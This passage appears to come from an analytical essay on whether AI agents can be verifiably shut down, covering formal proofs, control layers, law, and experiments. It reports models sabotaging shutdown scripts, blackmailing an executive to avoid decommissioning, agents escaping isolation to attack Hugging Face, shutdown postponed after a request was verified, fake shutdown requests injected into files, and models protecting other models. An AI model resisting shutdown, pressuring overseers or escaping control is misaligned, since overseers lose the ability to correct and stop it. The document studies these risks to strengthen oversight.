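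Gunter and colleagues measure how similar two systems are with a bisimulation metric. Two states are close if they give similar rewards and lead with similar probabilities to states that are themselves close. They prove that for any (N, ε)-safe system there is some distance δ such that every system closer than δ is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe, provided its safe states are isolated. Isolated means that no unsafe state lies within √δ of a safe one.

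Without isolation, the result can fail completely. Gunter and colleagues add a state in which the agent appears to have shut down but can escape with a tiny probability, which they call "playing dead", and they redirect every step that led to shutdown into this state. The new system can be arbitrarily close to the old one, yet near-optimal policies never reach a safe state. With 100 states, ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, their construction uses an escape probability below one in 100,000 per step, so a tester who watched for a few thousand steps would almost certainly not see the agent escape.

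The definition also permits behavior that corrigibility rules out. Gunter and colleagues point out that an agent can resist shutdown for a time and still meet the definition, as long as it eventually shuts down. Adding a 1/N chance of shutdown to every step would make any system safe in this sense, and for large N the change is small. Because the definition doesn't mention requests, an agent could ignore every order to stop and still meet it.

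A second result covers agents whose policy is fixed and known, such as a trained language model, whether or not that policy is near-optimal for any reward. Here the states include the model's internal representations of its inputs, and safety is the probability of reaching a safe state. If deployment inputs differ only slightly from test inputs, the result limits how far this probability can fall. This suits language models better than the first result, since they give nearly every output some small probability and would rarely meet an absolute requirement. But Gunter and colleagues warn that the changes both results cover may be too small to matter in practice. The second result also stops applying once further training changes the policy.

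## What must be added to a verified path, and how well it can be shown

Suppose a company promises a regulator that it will shut its AI agent down whenever it should. It can keep the promise if five things are true:

1. The model covers the system. It contains every step the agent can take, and no overseer step that might fail.
2. From every reachable state in the model, some path leads to Off.
3. The overseer can force the system along such a path, or the agent will cooperate.
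4. The overseer notices when shutdown is needed and asks for it in time.
5. Shutdown is acceptable when it comes, so the overseer has no reason to hold back.

A proof of AG EF Off establishes only that a path to shutdown exists from every reachable state. A proof of AG ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F Off also establishes that the overseer can force shutdown from each of those states, whether or not the agent cooperates. The rest of the argument for corrigibility needs other support.

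| Premise | What a proof can establish | What tests can add | What remains an assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model covers the system | nothing, since the proof starts from the model | steps that the designers left out | that no others are missing |
| A path exists | all of it | nothing further | nothing, within the model |
| The overseer can force shutdown | all of it | whether the real switch works | that the switch keeps working |
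| Or the agent will cooperate | cooperation by an agent whose objective is known exactly | how the agent responds to requests | that untested cases resemble tested ones |
| The overseer notices and asks | that the overseer has the information | how people behave in drills | that nobody misleads or distracts the overseer |
| Shutdown is acceptable | that the system halts in a state listed as safe | whether a rehearsed shutdown does damage | that the list is right |

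The probability of breaking the promise on a given occasion is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise fails. This holds even if the failures are related, as they might be when an agent that resists shutdown also hides the reason to shut it down. Suppose the designers estimate a 2% chance of a gap in the model, 3% of an agent that nobody can stop, 10% of an overseer who misses the warning, and 1% of a shutdown too harmful to request. The upper bound is then 16%, and a proof that the overseer can force shutdown removes the 3%, lowering the bound to 13%.

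### Controls that don't need the agent's cooperation

The main advantage of an enforceable path is that designers don't need to know what the agent is trying to do. They rarely know this about a trained model, and they would have to find out again after each round of training. A proof of enforceability covers every policy, so it still holds after retraining as long as the agent gains no new steps.

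Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how people halt dangerous machines, notes that in an agent built from a language model, the model only produces output. A separate program turns that output into action, for example by sending an email from an account whose password the program holds. This program is conventional software, so the overseer can stop it by revoking the password, closing the account or cutting the connection, whatever the model writes. Perez concludes that a stop must rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent, because instructions and training alone are not reliable enough.

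The extreme case is Thornley's example of MuZero, a game-playing program that doesn't know about shutdown and can't prevent it. Whether MuZero shuts down depends only on what people want. Thornley contrasts it with an imaginary agent called Robot, which knows that people could shut it down, has a goal, and can disable its own off switch, so whether it shuts down also depends on its own goal.

As long as an agent can't remove the path, its disposition is irrelevant to what happens after a press. If the model covers the system and the overseer can force shutdown, a press leads to Off even if the agent has every incentive to resist.

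But the agent's incentives affect how likely the model is to cover what the system does. When Soares and colleagues warned against building a system that wants to resist but cannot, one of their reasons was that any code that searches for ways to harm its designers seems dangerous, even if they expect the search to fail. Suppose an agent can do a million different things on a computer, and one of them, which the model omits, disables the switch. An agent with no interest in the switch that tries a thousand of these things at random has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disabling it. With the same proof and the same omission, an agent that looks for a way to disable the switch, trying a thousand different things a day, will find it within three years, and much sooner if it knows where to look.

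Perez describes a similar case from July 2026, during a test of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's models. About 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate through a shared store of software components that they were meant to read but not modify. They then reached the open internet, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A transition system based on the intended design would have had no step from one agent to another, so no proof about it would have covered their communication.

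Proving that shutdown can be enforced does not prevent an agent that can't touch its off switch from misleading the overseer or making itself too disruptive to shut down.

Soares and colleagues accept that simple agents are easy to make shut down. They think the problem arises only when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling the switch or manipulating people. Relying on an agent's inability to resist shutdown therefore seems sound for MuZero, but it becomes less sound with every tool designers add to make an agent useful. Thornley points out that if shutdownable agents can't be made useful, developers may choose to build useful agents that aren't shutdownable.

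External controls still seem worth building whatever one believes about an agent's disposition, because they work even against agents whose disposition nobody has established. Signs that an agent is inclined to resist should make designers less confident that their model is complete.

### A small verified module

Carey wants shutdown to work even when designers have made large errors elsewhere. He proposes a module that watches for shutdown commands and is small enough to verify rigorously, and he sets three requirements for the agent around it:

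1. The module can override the agent's actions.
2. The agent has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
3. The agent has some small incentive to keep it.

The agent must meet these requirements even if its reward function, its initial beliefs or its list of available actions is wrong.

Verification is well suited to the override, which depends on a small amount of code. The other two requirements concern the agent's incentives. Carey's examples show why he asks for a positive incentive as well as the absence of a negative one. The examples use his game in which a sign error makes one agent in ten overvalue a risky option. The designers have hard-coded the agent to obey shutdown orders, but it can choose a route on which the overseer never has a chance to give one.

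| Reward for shutting down | Effect of avoiding the button | Best result for the overseer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very large | irrelevant, as the agent always prefers shutdown | 0, because working agents shut down too |
| What the agent expects to get by continuing from the button | costs the agent slightly | 0.9 |
| The same | benefits the agent slightly | negative, whatever the overseer orders |

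Carey thinks removing the shutdown module is as likely to give the agent a slight benefit as a slight disadvantage, since the agent might find another use for the button's hardware or computing resources. A small incentive to keep the module would prevent its removal if the incentive were worth more to the agent than those resources.

Exact indifference doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves the agent's choice undefined. Designers could have the agent defer to the overseer whenever it is indifferent, but it would be indifferent whenever shutdown was possible, so it would always defer in those cases. Carey notes that this defeats the purpose of giving the agent autonomy.

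It is hard to see where the incentive to keep the module would come from. The reward function is the obvious source, but it is one of the parts that may be wrong, and a sign error could make it reward removing the module instead. Carey considers it quite feasible to describe agents that meet his requirements, but he does not construct one. Designers who can't supply the incentive have to keep the module out of the agent's reach, which again depends on whether their model lists everything the agent can reach.

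### Where a stop acts, and who controls it

The four-state system has one switch, but an agent built from a language model runs on equipment that several firms control. Perez lists six places where someone could halt such an agent.

| Place | Why a stop there may not be enough | Who usually controls it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | other systems may still carry out instructions it has issued | model provider |
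| Connections to tools and services | the program may retry or use another tool | firm that deploys the agent |
| The program's server | the program can start again elsewhere | deploying firm or cloud operator |
| The model's servers | the program keeps running, with its requests to tools already sent | model provider |
| The processors | existing export controls cover buying them, not running them | chip maker or regulator |
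| The power supply | effects elsewhere remain, and the logs may be lost | utility or data centre |

To verify shutdown for such a system, designers should define Off as a state in which the program and the model have both stopped working on the task and no instructions to other systems are still pending. Even then, shutdown doesn't undo payments the agent has made or messages it has sent.

The formula also has to specify whose cooperation it relies on. If one firm runs the program and another runs the model, ⟨⟨deployer, provider⟩⟩F Off can be true while ⟨⟨deployer⟩⟩F Off is false. In that case shutdown is enforceable only if the two firms act together, so they need to agree in advance who will act and on what signal.

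Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act, as Perez quotes it, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the human overseer to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". This is closer to enforceability than to availability, because a person must be able to make the system halt. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that a system should have operational constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself".

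Neither passage requires the agent to be corrigible, so an agent with a strong incentive to resist could satisfy both if its controls were good enough. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models covers disposition more fully. It treats losing the ability to shut down a model as a systemic risk and lists deception and resistance to goal modification among its possible sources.

Perez points out that the Act's stop provision also doesn't specify who may order a halt, what evidence justifies one, or what counts as a safe state. A separate article requires the firm using the system to suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, but no public authority has power over the stop button. Even so, the Act goes further than most rules. Of the forty laws, standards and company policies that Perez surveyed, seven contain a binding stop requirement, and only those of the EU,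 South Korea and Vietnam provide a way to stop a system in operation.

### When nobody presses the button

In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, that nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them, and that he later died. Anyone there could have stopped the escalator with a single action, so a model checker would have reported no fault.

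Perez also used two language models to classify about 1,400 incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents retained for analysis, nobody stopped the system. A stop was possible but absent in 632 cases, and in 506 of those the main thing missing was legal authority to order it. For physical harms and agentic systems, the missing element was usually technical. These figures aren't failure rates for shutdown buttons, because the incidents include things like deepfakes and fraud. Perez notes that the result depends heavily on how one classifies harmful content.

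An overseer may not know that there is anything to shut down. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only four days later. People also become less vigilant when they monitor a process that rarely requires action, as someone responsible for an emergency stop does.

An agent could also put pressure on the overseer. In a 2025 Anthropic study, leading models acting in a simulated company learned that they were about to be decommissioned. According to Perez, they blackmailed the executive responsible in 79% to 96% of runs. Perez cautions that such scenarios are stylised and that nobody knows how often this would happen in real use. But the study shows how a threat could leave the switch intact and still keep the overseer from pressing it.

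Shutdown can itself cause damage. Abruptly halting a chemical plant can cause the chemical release that the halt was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in stages. Soares and colleagues assumed that designers could specify a utility function for safe shutdown, but they called this unrealistic because defining safe shutdown is a difficult problem in its own right.

Designers can include part of this problem in the model. If they mark which halted states are safe, they can check

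AG ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F (Off ∧ Safe)

with the same backward search as before, starting only from the safe halted states. A successful check shows that the overseer can always bring the system to a halt that the designers consider safe. They still have to choose the right states, and rehearsed shutdowns can reveal mistakes in their choice.

### Tests of what models do when asked to stop

If the overseer can't force shutdown, it depends on the agent's cooperation, and for language models the evidence about cooperation comes mainly from experiments. In the best known, by Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, models could avoid a shutdown script and go on solving maths problems. Perez reports that the experiment included over 100,000 trials with thirteen models, and that some models resisted in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow shutdown. Most models were more likely to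 resist when this instruction was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

Grok 4 was the hardest model to stop, and usually resisted shutdown even when the user told it to comply. Thorstad reports that it still resisted in 67% of runs when the user told it to comply even if shutdown interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2% when the user told it that the instruction to comply took priority over "literally any other instruction".

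Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model learned that its next request for a problem would shut it down, and it was counted as complying only if it made that request immediately, without looking through its files first. The resulting rates aren't directly comparable with Palisade's, which counted only successful sabotage.

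| What the model was told | Compliance in 1,000 runs |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| That it might receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| That shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| To shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of the more than 500 runs with the clarified instructions. The DeepMind team concluded that it had been unclear to the models which instruction took priority. Whenever Gemini failed to comply despite the warning, its written reasoning mentioned a need to finish its task or save its progress. In 89% of those failures, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The team considers this evidence of a risk of accidents rather than of a survival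 drive, though it doesn't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

A commenter on the study objected that the models had still recognised that avoiding shutdown would help them reach their goal, and that the clear instruction had only outweighed this reasoning. Another replied that reasoning about a single task explains the results without any general tendency towards self-preservation. The disagreement matters for predicting what more capable models will do. But under either explanation, an overseer who needs the agent's cooperation today may find that shutdown depends on how carefully someone worded the instructions, and an overseer in an emergency might not word them well.

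A newer test lets agents check who is requesting shutdown. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) cut off records of software tasks partway through and inserted a shutdown request. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or check the request's digital signature before deciding. Seven models faced six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 tasks or recorded sessions, for a total of 63,000 evaluations. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and 1.4% on SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with coding agents).

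The researchers also ran the two benchmarks without the signature check. In another experiment, they planted fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the agents read while working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Non-compliance with signature check | Non-compliance without it | Fake requests obeyed, out of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
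| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

An agent that can't tell who sent a request risks either ignoring the overseer or obeying an impostor. Perez cites a real agent that shut itself down and deleted its files for a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. Obedience to the overseer therefore depends partly on a signature check, which designers can verify.

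However, authentication doesn't guarantee obedience. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a request and then postponed shutdown because it had finished a repair but not submitted it. It also received a warning that its budget was nearly used up, along with an order to stop, and treated this as a reason to work faster.

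Biyani and colleagues recorded only what each agent chose, and they note that choosing to stop doesn't establish that the process stays shut down. Their test measures how often an agent makes that choice, which would complement a verifier's proof that the choice leads to Off.

The test covers obedience but not the other things the overseer needs from the agent. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown would score as fully compliant.

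The test also does not cover an agent whose job is to shut down another agent. Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers did not settle on an explanation, but suggested that the models might be imitating human protectiveness or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. If an overseer gives an AI monitor control of the switch, the monitor's disposition needs testing too.

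### From tested situations to untested ones

Gemini's perfect score in 1,000 runs is good evidence, but it doesn't rule out occasional failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% only when p is above about 0.3%. A company that sent 10,000 such requests could still see about thirty failures. More successful runs would lower the 0.3% limit but never to zero, whereas a proof about a finite model can rule out failure in that model.

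The calculation also holds only if future requests resemble the tested ones. On the same Terminal-Bench tasks and with the same six prompts, Fable 5's non-compliance rate was 0.0% over 3,000 evaluations with the signature check and 23.0% over 300 without it. No statistical analysis of the responses with the check could have predicted the rate without it. The DeepMind team similarly warns that resistance could return in a modified version of its experiment.

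Krakovna and Kramar, whose work Thorstad discusses, offer one pessimistic model of untested situations. They assume that training ensures good behaviour in the situations an agent has met, and that all reward functions consistent with this are equally likely. The agent then faces a new situation where it can shut down or move to a state that it can keep returning to. For every reward function that favours shutdown, another swaps the rewards of these two states, and a sufficiently patient agent with the swapped function avoids shutdown. The probability of shutdown is therefore at most one half, and it falls further as the number of such alternative states grows.

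Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these reward functions are equally likely. Models learn concepts in training and apply them to new cases, so a model that has learned to honour shutdown requests will probably honour unfamiliar ones too. He seems right about this, since it would otherwise be hard to explain why several models comply almost always across three different collections of tasks. But learned behaviour can carry over unevenly. Qwen's non-compliance rate rose from 0.9% on the software repairs to 11.7% on the command-line tasks. (The two tests also used different interfaces, so the tasks may not be the whole cause.)

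A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. After the shutdown request, their estimates averaged about 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. Transcripts of real use averaged 0.81, so the SWE-chat tests looked about as realistic to these judges. This makes SWE-chat the most informative of the three about ordinary behaviour, although the estimates don't show whether the tested agents recognised the tests.

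Even a realistic test can miss a goal that a model acquired in training if the test gives the model no occasion to pursue it. The agents in this experiment were trying to complete assigned tasks. Biyani and colleagues warn that agents with misaligned goals of their own may resist more, and they suggest repeating the test on models deliberately trained to have such goals.
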